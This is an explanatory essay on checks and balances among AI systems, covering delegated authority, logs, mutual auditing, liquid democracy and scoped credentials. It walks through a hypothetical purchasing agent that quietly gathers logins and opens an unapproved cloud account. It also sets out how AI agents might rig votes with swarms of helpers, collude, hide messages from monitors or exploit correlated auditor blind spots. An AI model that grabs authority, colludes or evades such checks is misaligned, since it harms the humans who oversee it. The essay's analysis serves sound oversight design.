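# Checks and balances among AI systems: entrusted authority, logs and mutual auditing

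## What is being proposed?

Checks and balances among AI systems are arrangements in which several AI systems, together with the humans who use them, limit one another's power. Most AI safety work tries to make each system trustworthy, which researchers call alignment. Checks and balances come instead from constitutions and audit offices, which are designed to get tolerable results even if officeholders prove untrustworthy. In one version, AI systems hold only the authority that humans lend them, and other AI systems can vote to revoke it. Records of what each system did help settle who was in the right.

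An AI agent is a system that takes actions in the world, such as running code, sending messages or spending money. Suppose a delivery company gives an agent the job of renting computers for its overnight route planning, with a login at a cloud provider, a budget of $40,000 a month and permission to start and stop machines. In the second month, after its login lapses in the middle of a run, the agent asks for one that never expires, and an engineer agrees. A different engineer lets it create more logins so that it can run several plans at once. Then, without asking, it opens an account with a second provider whose prices are lower at night. By the fourth month, it can rent machines that no route plan needs, using logins that no employee has seen.

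Each step has an innocent explanation, and perhaps all the explanations are true. It is unclear who would notice the pattern. An accountant would see the invoices, but they stay within the budget. The cloud providers would see the agent as a customer who pays on time. Neither engineer knows what the other approved. The agent that schedules the route plans may be best placed to notice, since its data would show machines running with nothing to do, but nobody has told it to report such things. To stop the purchasing agent, an administrator could cancel the company's own logins in a minute, but could cancel the logins the agent made for itself only after learning that they exist.

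Authority means what an agent is both permitted and able to do, which here depends on its logins, budget and permissions. It differs from intelligence, since even a brilliant agent can't rent anything without a login. Entrustment is a revocable grant of authority by a human, either directly or through a chain of agents, as when the purchasing agent passes part of its budget to a helper. A power grab is an attempt by an AI system, or by people using one, to gain control that nobody with the right to grant it has granted. By that definition, the permanent login was not a power grab, because the engineer approved it, though that may have been unwise, but the second account could be the start of one.

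### The model in human government

Human governments have the same difficulty with officials, and James Madison gave the classic answer in the *Federalist* essays of 1788, which argued for ratifying the United States Constitution. In Federalist 47 he defined tyranny as the accumulation of legislative, executive and judicial power in the same hands, whether the holders had inherited it, appointed themselves or been elected. He read Montesquieu as allowing one branch partial control over another, and as objecting only when whoever held the whole power of one branch also held the whole power of another. In Federalist 51 he proposed keeping the branches within their limits by giving the officials of each both the constitutional means and the personal motives to resist encroachment by the others: "Ambition must be made to counteract ambition." A president's veto is one such means, and an official's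 attachment to the office supplies the motive. Madison still regarded dependence on the people as the primary control on government, and called the internal checks "auxiliary precautions".

In AI systems, both the means and the motives have to be designed. To resist another agent's encroachment, an agent needs a means of doing so, such as access to records or a vote. It also needs something that functions as a motive, which can only come from how its developers trained and instructed it.

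### The scheme in the LessWrong thread

*Half-baked alignment idea*, a discussion on LessWrong, contains a compact version of such a design. LessWrong is a forum where professionals and amateurs write about the risks of AI, and the discussion probably dates from about 2023, since it mentions ChatGPT and Bing's chatbot. The opening post, by a user called ozb, was more about training than government. ozb suggested using reinforcement learning, in which a program earns rewards for success, to train agents in a simulated world whose inhabitants differ widely in intelligence. In that world, it takes several agents to get food, every agent can expect to meet a cleverer one some day, and a crowd of weaker agents can defeat a stronger one. ozb hoped that agents would learn to respect weaker beings because they would want stronger ones to respect them, but admitted that the idea was not thought through.

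A commenter applied the idea outside the simulation. Somebody had asked how anyone could measure cooperation when an agent can fake it. The commenter suggested looking at how an agent's actions affect others' success in pursuing their own goals, and whether those others want to "vote out" the agent, ending its power to make decisions and use resources. ozb replied that this was more or less what was intended. A fuller set of rules followed after another participant pointed out how easily an agent could rig such a vote.

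Each human has one vote, but an AI system does not get one just by existing. It has only the authority that humans entrust to it, directly or indirectly. If it needs more, it must justify the request to humans and other AI systems. It cannot ask for very much for itself alone, because many AI systems and people would share any task that requires a lot of authority. Others can vote an AI system out. Because they might misuse that power, logs let other agents examine the "minds" of both sides in a dispute and judge which side acted properly.

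The commenter counts humans as agents too, but limiting the term to AI systems is more convenient for rules that treat humans and AI systems so differently. Voting out an agent might involve suspending it, stripping its authority or deleting it, and "removal" covers any of these when others decide on it. A log is a stored record of an agent's actions, its messages and, where available, its reasoning. For present-day systems, that reasoning usually means the chain of thought, which is the text a model writes while working towards an answer or an action. This text may not reflect what drives the model's behaviour. Mutual auditing means that agents examine one another's logs and conduct and report what they find.

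The commenter's rules would have placed more checks on the purchasing agent. Its request for a permanent login would have gone to the scheduling agent as well as to an engineer, and the scheduling agent might have pointed out that a login renewable every week would be enough. An agent with no budget might have held the power to create logins. The log would have shown the account at the second provider with no matching grant, and any agent that compared the log with the grants could have called for removal. The purchasing agent could then have used the same log to defend itself, perhaps by showing that the night prices were lower and that it had rented nothing else there.

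The sketch is only a few short paragraphs long and leaves much open, including what majority is needed for removal, who counts the votes and who keeps the logs. It is also unclear how AI systems can vote anybody out if only humans have votes. The natural reading is that an agent uses voting weight that a human has delegated to it, as a shareholder's proxy does, though the commenter does not say so.

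Other participants in the thread raised several problems. An ambitious agent could build a swarm of small, obedient AI systems and outvote everybody else, which computer scientists call a Sybil attack. Deceptive thoughts could go unnoticed if nobody can read all of an AI system's thinking. Rewarding agents for convincing others that they behave well may lead to an endless arms race between deception and detection. Those with the power to remove agents may also use it on one that has done nothing wrong. The commenter immediately acknowledged this last risk, which the logs are meant to reduce.

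### Granting, watching and withdrawing

The rules combine three functions that are easier to assess separately: granting authority, monitoring how agents use it, and withdrawing it. At the delivery company, the engineers grant authority and the administrator can withdraw it, but hardly anyone monitors its use, which is why the trouble progresses as far as it does.

Granting permissions carefully limits what an agent can gain by asking. Splitting a large task among many agents does this, because each agent starts with few permissions. But a power grab, by definition, bypasses the granting process. Having few permissions gives an agent less to work with if it attempts one, which is useful, but nobody can detect an attempt from the list of permissions alone.

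The watchers do that job, and they need to know what humans have granted as well as what the agent has done. The second cloud account looks normal until someone compares it with the list of approvals. Watching can also fail when there are many watchers. In collusion, agents that should check one another act together against the rules. In shared failure, several checks fail at once from a common cause, without any agreement among the agents. This can happen when all the auditing agents are copies of one model and the same trick gets past every copy.

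Withdrawing authority works best when the agent still depends on someone else to exercise it. The company can freeze a budget or cancel a login, but it cannot so easily recall data that the agent has already copied to another provider. A vote to remove the agent also changes nothing on a machine that the voters cannot reach. One commenter in the thread asked for a way for AI systems to stop each other quickly without having to fight. That depends more on switches and logins than on voting, because a vote has no effect unless there is a way to enforce it.

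Madison's warning about accumulation applies to these functions too. One suggestion in the thread is that the smartest AI systems might be safe if they had little authority and could only monitor the others, raise the alarm and switch off any that misbehaved. Separating intelligence from authority is sensible, and it fits another remark in the discussion, that humans could hold more authority than AI systems while being less intelligent. But a system that watches every other agent and can switch any of them off has considerable authority, and it could disable the agents in a position to report it.

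### Noticing a power grab and preventing one

The commenter said the scheme was "not completely fool proof" and claimed only that attempts at a power grab would be unlikely to happen "completely under the radar". Once an attempt is noticed, stopping it requires someone who understands what the log shows and still has the power to act on it when action is needed.

Others can be very likely to notice a grab and still often fail to stop it. Let *d* be the chance that they notice a grab while it is under way, and *r* the chance that, having noticed, they undo it in time. If unnoticed grabs always succeed, the overall chance of success is 1 − *dr*. With *d* at 95% and *r* at 50%, the agent succeeds 52.5% of the time. Even if better logs raised *d* to 100%, the agent would still succeed 50% of the time, because the response would fail that often.

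Noticing can also deter a power grab. Suppose that an agent weighs gains against losses, which is an assumption about how training has shaped it. If success is a gain of *G* and removal is a loss of *L*, the agent expects to lose from an attempt once *dr*, the share of attempts that the watchers catch and reverse, exceeds *G*/(*G* + *L*). The threshold is half when the gain and loss are equal, and 99% when the gain is 99 times the loss. So visibility should deter petty overreach, such as padding a computing budget, much better than it deters an attempt that would put the agent permanently beyond anyone's control.

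*What if we made AIs debate, compete with, or oversee each other?* makes a similar point with a parable. The page is on the If Anyone Builds It website, which accompanies Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's 2025 book on superintelligent AI. In the parable, some children keep power over a group of sociopaths by paying, from a chest of treasure, any sociopath who informs on a plot. This works until the sociopaths are able to take the chest. In the terms used above, *r* then falls to zero, and *d* no longer matters much. The page concludes that if humans cannot get one AI system to do good work, adding more is unlikely to help. That conclusion seems too quick for systems that cannot yet take the chest, since an early report gives humans time to change logins, cancel other entrustments and look for the same conduct elsewhere. The argument is still a strong objection to relying on such reports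 indefinitely.

ozb did not expect the watching to catch everyone either. Under the follow-up post, *More thoughts resulting from my previous post*, a commenter predicted that a population of agents policing itself would settle at a roughly constant number of rogues, catching some and missing others. The commenter argued that deception and detection both take resources, and that past some point neither side gains by using more. If the rogues ever vanished, the ability to detect them would decline too. ozb agreed, and claimed only that this balance could be made better, in expected value, than any other outcome that seemed plausible.

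The commenter compared the result to human societies, which tolerate some crime because eliminating it would be too burdensome. The comparison is fair for most misconduct by agents, but not for a large enough power grab. A thief who escapes leaves the police and courts just as able to resist the next theft, whereas an agent that gets away with such a power grab may end up controlling the logs and logins, leaving no steady state to return to.

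## Why might several AI systems keep one another in check, and why might they not?

Removing an agent by vote requires voters who are willing to vote against it. At the delivery company, the scheduling agent would have to report the purchasing agent instead of ignoring or helping it. Advocates of mutual restraint think good design can get systems to do this even if no single system deserves trust. Critics expect sufficiently advanced systems to find that they gain more by cooperating with one another at humans' expense.

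### Restraint without trust

Eric Drexler, an engineer who earlier worked on nanotechnology, had a version of the idea by about 1990, when the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky urged him to publish it. Drexler (2019) set it out at length in *Reframing Superintelligence*, and *AI Safety Without Trusting AI* adapts that argument and adds comments from 2025. He considers superintelligent systems, which are far more capable than humans, and assumes that some of them might try to deceive people. He claims that a group of such systems can still give trustworthy answers even if none of its members is trustworthy.

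AI systems can collude most easily when they are few and similar, can communicate freely, observe one another's actions and interact repeatedly, and when one system's refusal would not stop the plan. Drexler would have designers reverse each of these conditions by using many systems with different training and opposed objectives, restricting which ones can exchange messages, and telling each only what its task requires. Each system would make one decision at a time with no memory of earlier ones, so it could not return a favour. The designers would also arrange the work so that a single honest critic could expose a deception.

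At the delivery company, models from three developers might each propose a computing plan for the coming month. Several critics would examine the proposals without knowing which model wrote each one or being able to message the models. A proposer trying to include unneeded machines would have to hide them from every critic, and couldn't offer the critics anything for their silence. An employee would read the criticisms and choose a plan, and other agents would carry it out and check the spending.

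Drexler thinks developers have ordinary reasons to work this way, since competition tends to improve proposals and critics catch mistakes as well as plots. That is plausible for planning and answering questions, the tasks his original argument covers. It is less plausible for the purchasing agent, which is useful largely because it remembers last month's prices and can message the scheduling agent when a run is late. A company would have to give up some of that usefulness to make collusion harder, and it has little reason to if it isn't worried about collusion.

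### Rivals that report one another

David Brin, a novelist who trained as a physicist, relies more on rivalry. In WIRED's *Give Every AI a Soul—or Else*, Brin (2023) complained that almost everyone pictures AI as a corporate slave, an ever-spreading blob or a single all-powerful machine, and that all three pictures lead to disaster. He argued that only accountability has ever curbed thieves or kings, and that societies get it by setting lawyer against lawyer and company against company. He said AI systems should hold one another accountable in the same way, because soon nothing else would be fast enough to catch an AI system that lies or cheats.

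Brin's proposal requires AI systems to be distinct individuals of roughly equal strength. Each of the more capable systems would keep an identifying "soul kernel" in one piece of hardware, though most of its computing could happen elsewhere. Customers and rival systems could query the kernel and refuse to do business with any system that failed to answer. A weaker system would need a stronger one to vouch for it. A system that reported a rival's wrongdoing would earn more memory, processing power or access to physical resources. Brin did not know whether this would work, but he thought nothing else could. He still recommended the same method in January 2026, in Imagining the Digital Future's *The Future Is Not Determined by AI's Capabilities*.

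The rewards for reporting other systems are in tension with the requirement that all the systems be equally strong. If each successful report raised a system's computing power by 5%, fifteen reports would double it, and the others would most need to watch the system with the most successful reports.

The hope is older than Brin's essay. *Mind Children*, a page from the Foresight Institute, a nonprofit that promotes emerging technologies, credits Hans Moravec's book of the same name with an earlier version. In that version, a great diversity of "mega minds" compete vigorously under civil rules while humans look on.

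Rules like those in the constitution Madison defended might keep every AI system too weak to get much done without others' cooperation. Each system would then have a reason to defend the rules, whatever its goals, because it would depend on them whenever it traded or asked for help. This approach is attractive because nobody would first have to work out how to give an AI system the right values. But the branches of government restrain one another partly because politicians find it hard to conspire. They can't inspect each other's intentions, they bargain slowly, and someone usually reveals the plan. AI systems may not have those handicaps, so they might find it easier to conspire.

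### How rivals might become allies

Eliezer Yudkowsky's *AGI Ruin* (2022), a numbered list of reasons to expect advanced AI to be lethal, contains two points against relying on AI systems to check one another. In point 34, Yudkowsky imagines 20 superintelligent systems with different goals, plus humanity, and expects the 20 to cooperate with one another and leave humanity out. To make a deal, each party needs some assurance that the others will keep it. The systems might get that assurance by reasoning about one another's code, which humans can't do reliably.

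Point 35 applies the same thought to an AI system that checks another's work. Suppose a designer that secretly wants as many staples as possible draws up plans for microscopic machines, and a checker that secretly wants paperclips has to approve them. Without knowing what the checker wants, the designer can commit itself to sharing half the universe with any checker that approves the plans. If the checker can verify that commitment by examining how the designer works, it gets half the universe for approving the plans and only what humans have offered for reporting them. In a simpler version, the plans contain hidden code for a new AI system that would divide the universe between the two, and a superhuman checker would recognise that code.

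Yudkowsky notes that a human-level intelligence could not verify such a commitment. His example therefore gives little reason to expect auditors of roughly human ability to strike this kind of bargain, though they might collude in cruder ways. It also does not show when the danger begins.

*A Common Sense Argument for Mutually Misaligned AGIs*, a post on the Alignment Forum, makes a similar case that does not depend on reading code. In its example, two colonising nations that hate each other arrive in a tribe's territory, and a clever member of the tribe offers to help one against the other, asking little in return. But the nations' representatives meet each other far more often than they meet the tribe, so they have more chances to negotiate. Each side learns of the scheme and uses it as a bargaining chip, the rival makes a better offer, and the nations end up conspiring against the tribe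 even though they still hate each other.

Drexler's limits on messages would target this advantage. The post gives two reasons to doubt that the limits would work. Superintelligent systems might hide messages in ordinary text, and a system assigned to find them might be persuaded by the first one it read. Or the systems might not need messages, because systems that reason well enough would reason alike, and each could work out what the others would do. Hidden messages seem the more serious worry, because a plot requires the systems to settle how to divide the gains and when to act, and two systems could agree on every fact without settling either.

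### Would the watchers fail together?

The two sides disagree about four conditions: whether the systems fail independently, whether their interests conflict, whether they are similarly capable, and whether they benefit from reporting one another. Independence matters even if no system schemes, and it is the easiest of the four to quantify.

Suppose that three reviewers each miss 10% of violations. If their misses are independent, all three miss the same violation 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.1% of the time. Now suppose that 5% of violations fall into a blind spot that all three share, perhaps because they learned from the same examples. If each reviewer still misses 10% overall, it misses about 5.3% of the violations outside the blind spot. Together they miss 5% + 95% × 0.053³, which is just over 5%, or about fifty times as many as before. Testing the reviewers one at a time would not reveal the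 difference. Ten reviewers with the same blind spot would still miss 5% of violations, whereas ten independent reviewers would miss one in ten billion.

Statisticians summarise this kind of overlap as an effective number of reviewers, *n*/(1 + (*n* − 1)*ρ*), where *n* is the actual number of reviewers and *ρ* is the average correlation between their errors. *ρ* is 0 when the errors are independent and 1 when they are identical. In the example *ρ* is about 0.47, so the three reviewers are equivalent to about one and a half independent ones.

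Current models can overlap even more than that. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, had GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 pick the better of two responses in 400 pairs where the right choice was already on record. Each model was right 91–93% of the time. The correlation between their errors was 0.56, so the three were equivalent to about 1.4 independent judges, and they made the same error 7.7 times as often as they would have if their errors were independent. The three models came from different companies, but in a wider comparison of six leading models, errors were about as correlated between providers as within one.

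Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, found that nine somewhat older models from seven families were worth about two independent votes when judging whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, when fewer than one would be expected if their errors were independent. Kohli counted the majority view of 100 human annotators as correct, so on some of those items the models may have given a reasonable minority answer. Neither experiment asked models to look for violations in an agent's log, and auditors might overlap more or less than these judges did.

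Still, the results are evidence against relying on auditors from different developers to provide diversity, which is the easiest way to follow Drexler's advice. They don't show whether his further measures, such as giving the auditors different information and opposed objectives, would work better. The results also raise a problem for Brin, who expects AI watchers to keep up with other AI systems because both are "made of the same stuff". That similarity could also give them the same blind spots.

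Hossain and colleagues got more independence by mixing strong judges with weak ones. Adding five small models to the six leading ones raised the effective number of judges from 1.9 to 3.8. But the mixed panel's majority was right only 91.5% of the time, against 93.3% for GPT, Claude and Grok alone. It may therefore be hard to find judges that are both independent and comparable in ability. If a company picks the auditors most capable of understanding a clever agent, they may all overlook the same trick.

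### Would reporting pay?

Agents with conflicting interests won't necessarily inform on one another. A system whose goal is to make staples and one whose goal is to make paperclips have conflicting plans for the universe, but each would achieve more with half of it than with none. They would have nothing to bargain over only if every gain for one were an equal loss for the other, and that condition fails if humans threaten both.

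A rough calculation suggests that the more AI systems a plot involves, the smaller the reward needed to get one of them to report it. Suppose that *n* systems could together seize something worth *V* and split it equally, but that the attempt fails if any of them reports it. Each partner stays silent with probability *s*, independently of the others. Joining the plot is then worth *s*ⁿ⁻¹ × *V*/*n* to each system, and a system that only compares payoffs will report if the reward for reporting is higher. With two systems and *s* at 95%, the reward has to exceed 47.5% of *V*. With 20 systems, the threshold is only 1.9%, because each share is smaller and more partners might report the plot. Punishing the plotters would lower both figures.

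The calculation supports Drexler's preference for large groups and for tasks where a single defector can spoil a plot. If some of the systems could succeed without the others, one refusal would not stop them. Using copies of a single model would also weaken the arrangement, since they would probably all talk or all stay silent. With 20 such copies, the reward would have to exceed 4.75% of *V*.

Yudkowsky's verified commitments would raise *s* to 100%, and the required reward with 20 systems to 5% of *V*, which is not much higher than the figure for copies. The size of *V* is a greater difficulty. A company could easily offer a system more than its share of a padded cloud budget, but if the systems stood to gain the universe, humans could offer nothing comparable to a twentieth of it.

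Some systems might report without any reward, because their developers succeeded in training them to side with humans. *The Polarity Problem*, a draft essay on whether one dominant AI system or many would be safer, supposes that each new system has a 10% chance of sharing human values. If those chances are independent, a group of 20 has an 88% chance of containing at least one ally. One ally may be enough to raise the alarm, but winning a vote takes a majority, and the chance that most of the 20 are allies is less than one in a million. Training can therefore succeed far less often in a scheme that needs one honest reporter than in one that needs an honest majority. But if all 20 systems went through the same flawed training, their chances would not be independent, and the chance of finding an ally among them might be little better than 10%.

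A promised reward also works only if the agent expects to keep the reward. Salib and Goldstein (2026), writing in the *Virginia Law Review*, argue that current law is likely to trap humans and AI systems in a prisoner's dilemma. Each side does best by permanently disempowering or destroying the other, whatever the other does, although the conflict would badly harm both. They propose giving AI systems some of the rights that corporations already have, including the right to make contracts and hold property, so that AI systems would have a stake in peace.

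Secure property rights for AI systems would also make rewards for reporting more credible. But they conflict with the principle that humans can revoke any authority an agent holds, because an agent that owns money can spend it in ways nobody approved. A small reward might be a tolerable exception, but one large enough to compete with a share in a successful power grab would give the agent much of the power that the scheme is supposed to protect.

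### A balance that leaves humans out

Comparable ability might stop any one AI system from dominating the others, but the systems could still dominate humans together. At the Berlin Conference of 1884–85, rival powers agreed on rules for claiming territory in Africa without any African ruler taking part. The great powers of Europe then avoided war with one another for almost three decades, but the balance among them did not protect Africans.

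Defenders of the constitutional approach can reply that AI systems would still gain from trading with humans, even if they were better than humans at everything. Under the economic principle of comparative advantage, each party gains by specialising in whatever it gives up least to produce. The principle is sound, but it shows only that both sides can do better with trade than without it. Humans could still earn too little to live on, and the stronger party could take what it wants instead of buying it.

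Humans therefore need some source of power besides the rivalry among AI systems. In Drexler's design, people choose which plans go ahead. In the LessWrong scheme, every grant of authority traces back to a human. Either arrangement gives people real control as long as they hold the logins and can reach the machines. They have less control if they depend on AI advisers to tell them what a plan would do. Competing advisers would help, since they could criticize each other's false claims, but a person who can't follow the dispute may just side with the more persuasive adviser. The delivery company's administrator is in a better position, able to cancel every login the company has on record without understanding the agents' arguments.

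## How would an AI system be given authority, and how could it cheat the vote?

The existing system most like the LessWrong scheme is liquid democracy, in which people either vote on a question themselves or delegate their vote to someone they trust, who can delegate it again. Some political parties have used it since about 2010, and organisations that run on blockchains, which are shared ledgers that no single owner can alter, have used it too. Their experience shows how delegated votes accumulate and how people have manipulated the count.

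*The Fluid Mechanics of Liquid Democracy* (Gölz, Kahng and colleagues, 2018) defines a voter's weight as one plus the weights of everyone who delegates to that voter. An AI system has no vote of its own in the LessWrong scheme, so its weight would be the number of humans whose votes reach it, directly or through other agents.

### Fifteen choices, 55 votes

Suppose 100 people share a system with several agents. Forty of them delegate their votes to agent A, which passes those votes to agent B. Another 15 delegate to B directly, and the remaining 45 cast their own votes. B then casts 55 votes and decides every question that needs a simple majority, though only 15 people chose it. If B passed all its votes to agent C, C would decide those questions even though nobody chose it.

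The most direct remedy is to let A pass on a vote only if the voter has agreed. If 12 of the 40 agree, B casts 27 votes and A keeps 28. But people might agree without thinking, as they do with the terms of most software.

A cap on votes is easier to get around. Suppose no agent may cast more than 30 votes. B can accept only 15 of A's votes, so A has to cast the other 25 itself. If A copies B's ballot, the result is the same as without the cap. Gölz and colleagues cite this as a reason not to cap delegation among humans, because a cap would only hide the delegation. Copying a ballot is even easier for an AI agent, and B could also start a second copy of itself to hold the excess votes.

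Expiry dates end delegations that people have forgotten. If every delegation lapses after 90 days and 60% of B's 55 supporters renew, B keeps 33 votes. The other 22 must vote directly or have no vote counted. Expiry may also let the agents that send the most reminders keep the most votes.

If people can revoke their votes instantly, B loses its majority once five of the 55 withdraw. But they first have to find out how B voted, and the 40 who chose A may not know that B has their votes. Gölz and colleagues point out that a delegate can do serious damage before the delegators notice. An agent can act on a decision within seconds, while its supporters may check on it once a week. Revocation therefore protects people much better when important decisions take effect only after a delay.

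Delegated votes can also disappear. If B crashes, the system loses 55 votes at once, and 23 of the 45 remaining voters can decide the outcome. In *Resilient Liquid Democracy*, Li and Pournaras (2026) propose that each voter rank several delegates and fill in a fallback ballot, which counts only if every delegate fails. They simulated this with real ballots from a vote on local projects in the Swiss town of Aarau. When the most popular delegates failed, the method reduced the share of lost votes from 26% to 3%. Aarau's voters had all voted directly, so the researchers had to model whom they would have chosen as delegates.

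B should not vote on its own request for more authority, but simply excluding it would leave the 55 people behind B without a vote. Their fallback ballots could count on that question instead.

### Turning votes into permissions

After a vote to give the delivery company's purchasing agent $40,000 a month, another system has to turn the decision into a login before the agent can rent anything. The cloud provider then has to accept that login and refuse everything else.

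Engineers use scoped credentials for this, which are digital passes that list what their holders may do. The purchasing agent's pass might cover one provider, 50 machines and one week, with no power to create further logins. The provider's server would check the pass on every request. Because this check runs outside the model, the agent cannot get past it with a persuasive argument. If the voters withdraw their support, the issuer stops renewing the pass, which expires within the week. The server could cut the agent off sooner by also checking a list of cancelled passes.

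Goujon (2026), in *Agentic Architecture of Information Systems*, uses separate components to decide on a permission, issue it and enforce it. An enforcement point outside the model allows only actions with a verified authorisation. Goujon, who works at IBM France, argues that the design guarantees this if every route to an action has a working enforcement point, the cryptographic keys are safe and the action carried out is the one that the system verified. The book is conceptual and reports no measurements. Its assumptions would be hard to meet at the delivery company, because the account at the second provider was a route with no enforcement point.

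For riskier actions, a system can require joint approval, as banks do when two employees must sign for a large payment. Chen, Jing and colleagues (2026), in *AuthorityLens*, offer a way to tell whether an agent system enforces this. They list outcomes that matter, such as deleting a file outside the agent's workspace or reading a file of passwords, and look for the smallest group of people or AIs that can cause each one. The group has one member if an agent can delete the file alone, and two if the agent also needs a reviewer's approval on every available route.

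Adding an agent can either replicate authority or separate it. If the purchasing agent gives a helper a copy of its login, either agent can rent machines alone. This replicates the authority and gives the company one more agent to watch. If the purchasing agent can only request machines and a second agent has to approve the request, neither can rent anything alone. This separates the authority, and it is the only one of the two arrangements in which the second agent is a check on the first.

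Chen and colleagues examined 13 configurations of three coding agents, which write and run software: OpenAI's Codex, Google's Gemini CLI and the open-source OpenCode. They inspected the source code, ran controlled experiments and analyzed 599 outcomes.

| Configuration | Outcomes the system can reach, of 599 | Average participants needed |
|---|---|---|
| Codex, asking the user for approval | 597 | 1.47 |
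| Codex, full access | 599 | 1.00 |
| OpenCode, Build or Plan mode | 537 | 1.00 |
| Gemini CLI, default mode | 552 | 1.86 |
| Gemini CLI, default mode with a reviewing model | 552 | 2.84 |

The names of the settings were a poor guide to what each agent could do. Full access added only two outcomes for Codex, and its main effect was to remove the second participant from 279 others. OpenCode's Plan mode restricts ordinary file editing, but the agent could reach the same outcomes as in Build mode because it could still edit files by running commands. Gemini CLI's planning mode removed the command line, which cut the reachable outcomes from 552 to 76.

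When Codex started additional assistants, each eligible one had the same authority as the original, so adding them did not by itself create a check. Chen and colleagues give a participant a score of 1 for each outcome it can bring about alone and 1/2 for each that needs a partner, then average over the whole list of outcomes. In approval mode, Codex's main assistant could reach 318 outcomes alone and 279 with the user, so it scored (318 + 279/2)/599, or 0.76. The new assistants also scored 0.76, and the original's score did not fall. But in a Gemini mode that rarely asks the user for approval, adding a reviewing model cut the main assistant's score from 0.92 to 0.47.

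The experiments also favour limiting what an agent can access over checking what it requests. A check may miss a dangerous request in an unfamiliar form, but if the system has also blocked access to the files, the agent still cannot reach them.

These measurements show what each system makes possible but don't estimate how often it happens. They also count every reviewer as a full participant, even one that is careless or similar to the agent under review. Leading models often make the same errors, so three participants may provide much less than three independent judgements.

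### AgentCity and NetX

*AgentCity* (Ruan and Zhang, 2026) combines voting and enforcement in a single design for agents that belong to different owners. The design has three branches: agents legislate by agreeing on how to divide up a job, software executes the agreement, and humans judge disputes and impose sanctions. The agreements are smart contracts, programs on a blockchain that carry out their own terms.

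Five agents must sponsor a proposal. The agents see evidence about past performance, take a straw poll, debate for up to three rounds and then rank all the proposals. At least 60% of the agents must take part. Software compares each pair of proposals and picks the one that wins the most comparisons, but rejects that winner if it exceeds the budget or breaks the separation between branches. A clerk agent copies the approved terms into a standard contract, and another program checks that the clerk hasn't changed anything.

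Humans set the rules for evaluating agents, including how quickly reputations change, how much money each agent must deposit, and when the system should freeze a suspicious agent. Agents set the operational rules for each job, so they can vote for a later deadline but not for a better reputation. The two kinds of rule are not fully separate, because agents also set the quality standards for the jobs they will do.

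Every agent can be traced to a human owner, who loses money if the agent misbehaves. A panel of at least five human adjudicators can freeze agents and order sanctions, and two-thirds of the panel can penalise one of its own members. Ruan and Zhang concede that the design has no defence if the adjudicators fail and most of the voting agents are hostile. They also assume the clerk agents are trustworthy, which is a large assumption because the clerks register the participants, run the debates and write the contracts.

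There is almost no evidence yet about how well this works. Ruan and Zhang of the NetX Foundation planned 40 runs with 200 agents each. When they wrote their paper, they had completed only pilot studies with five agents and mock contracts, which showed that the experiment was feasible. The full experiment includes an attack by five agents that submit identical rankings, which the paper acknowledges is the easiest kind of voting bloc to detect.

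*From Logic Monopoly to Social Contract* (Ruan, 2026) describes a more ambitious version for whole economies of AI-run businesses. Tasks run in hardware enclaves, which are sealed parts of a processor that can prove what program they are running. An independent branch checks the results before anyone receives them and refers disputes to a "Judicial DAO", a decentralised autonomous organisation that makes decisions by votes that smart contracts carry out. The working paper has not been peer reviewed, and its main example, a payment across several countries, walks through the design without testing it. The NetX foundation has an interest in the design's success because it would supply both the blockchain and the token that participants use.

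### A thousand helpers

An agent that is losing a vote might try to create more voters. Suppose it starts 1,000 obedient helpers in a system with 100 humans. If every human and every agent has one vote, the helpers cast about 91% of the votes. If only humans are given votes, which they can delegate to agents, the helpers add no votes. An agent holding 55 delegated votes could divide them among its 1,000 helpers, but the total would still be 55.

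AgentCity gives each voting agent one vote and relies mainly on the deposit to defend against a swarm attack. If registration required $500 for each agent, the 1,000 helpers would tie up $500,000. That would deter someone with little money, but a rich attacker could put up the money to win a majority and hope to get it back. The system also looks for agents whose rankings are suspiciously similar, though Ruan and Zhang say this check may miss small groups or groups that coordinate only on important votes. Since AgentCity already records who owns each agent, one vote per owner would be a stronger rule.

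If every vote has to start with a human, an attacker has to register fake people. Proof of personhood means checking that each voter is a real person who has not already registered. A company can check voters against its payroll. An open system could ask for government documents, hold meetings in person or scan people's irises, as the World project does. Each method has drawbacks. Some people lack documents, and a government that issues them could also issue extra ones. Iris scans require people to trust someone with data they can never change. Even a perfect check shows only that a real person registered, and that person could later rent out the account or let an agent run it.

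A swarm can still do harm when votes are counted properly. If a thousand helpers have copies of one login, they can all use it, and the owner's authority becomes harder to withdraw. If each helper also received its own monthly budget of $40,000, the swarm could spend $40 million a month. AgentCity prevents this overspending by requiring the budgets for the parts of a job to total no more than the budget for the whole job.

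### When everyone trusts the same delegate

An agent may not need fake voters if enough real voters delegate their votes to it. Germany's Pirate Party adopted the liquid democracy platform LiquidFeedback in 2010. *Voting Behaviour and Power in Online Democracy* (Kling, Kunegis and colleagues, 2015) analysed records of 13,836 users and 14,964 delegations over more than three years. Most voters had no delegated votes, and only 38 ever had more than 100. The inequality grew over time. Gölz and colleagues cite a report in *Der Spiegel* that one such super-voter's vote was "like a decree", though he held no party office.

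The super-voters mostly used their power with restraint. Without any delegated votes, 84.9% of the results would have been the same, and powerful voters reversed a result only about a third as often as they could have. Kling and colleagues attribute this restraint to careful choice of delegates, public voting and the risk of losing delegations at any moment, but they see no reason to assume it will last.

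It is unclear how much of this would apply to AI agents. Kling and colleagues suggest that super-voters felt social pressure not to defeat other members' proposals, which an agent might not feel. An agent could also follow every issue on behalf of millions of people, which no human delegate has time to do, so delegations might become much more concentrated. Li and Pournaras warn that if many voters delegate to the same model, one failure or bias affects all their votes. Dividing the votes among several agents that run on that model would reduce each agent's total but would not remove this risk.

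Concentrating votes in one delegate can make decisions worse, even when that delegate is unusually competent. Suppose that 101 people each judge a yes-or-no question correctly 60% of the time, and that their errors are independent. Their majority will be right about 98% of the time. If they all delegate to an expert who is right 80% of the time, the group does worse because individual errors no longer cancel out. The expert would do better than the majority if the 101 people tended to make the same mistakes. *Tracking Truth with Liquid Democracy* (2021) describes earlier theoretical work which found that, even if people delegate only to those more competent than themselves, some patterns of delegation give a few voters so much weight that accuracy falls.

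Gölz and colleagues propose asking each delegator to name two acceptable delegates and letting software choose between them to even out the weights. If the 40 people behind A had also named agent D, the software could have sent 20 of their votes to D, leaving B with 35 votes instead of 55. In their mathematical model, where newcomers pick delegates at random, the largest weight grows far more slowly with two options than with one. Two options also helped in simulations where newcomers favoured popular delegates, but allowing three or more helped only slightly more. The method spreads power best if the two agents run on different models and judge differently.

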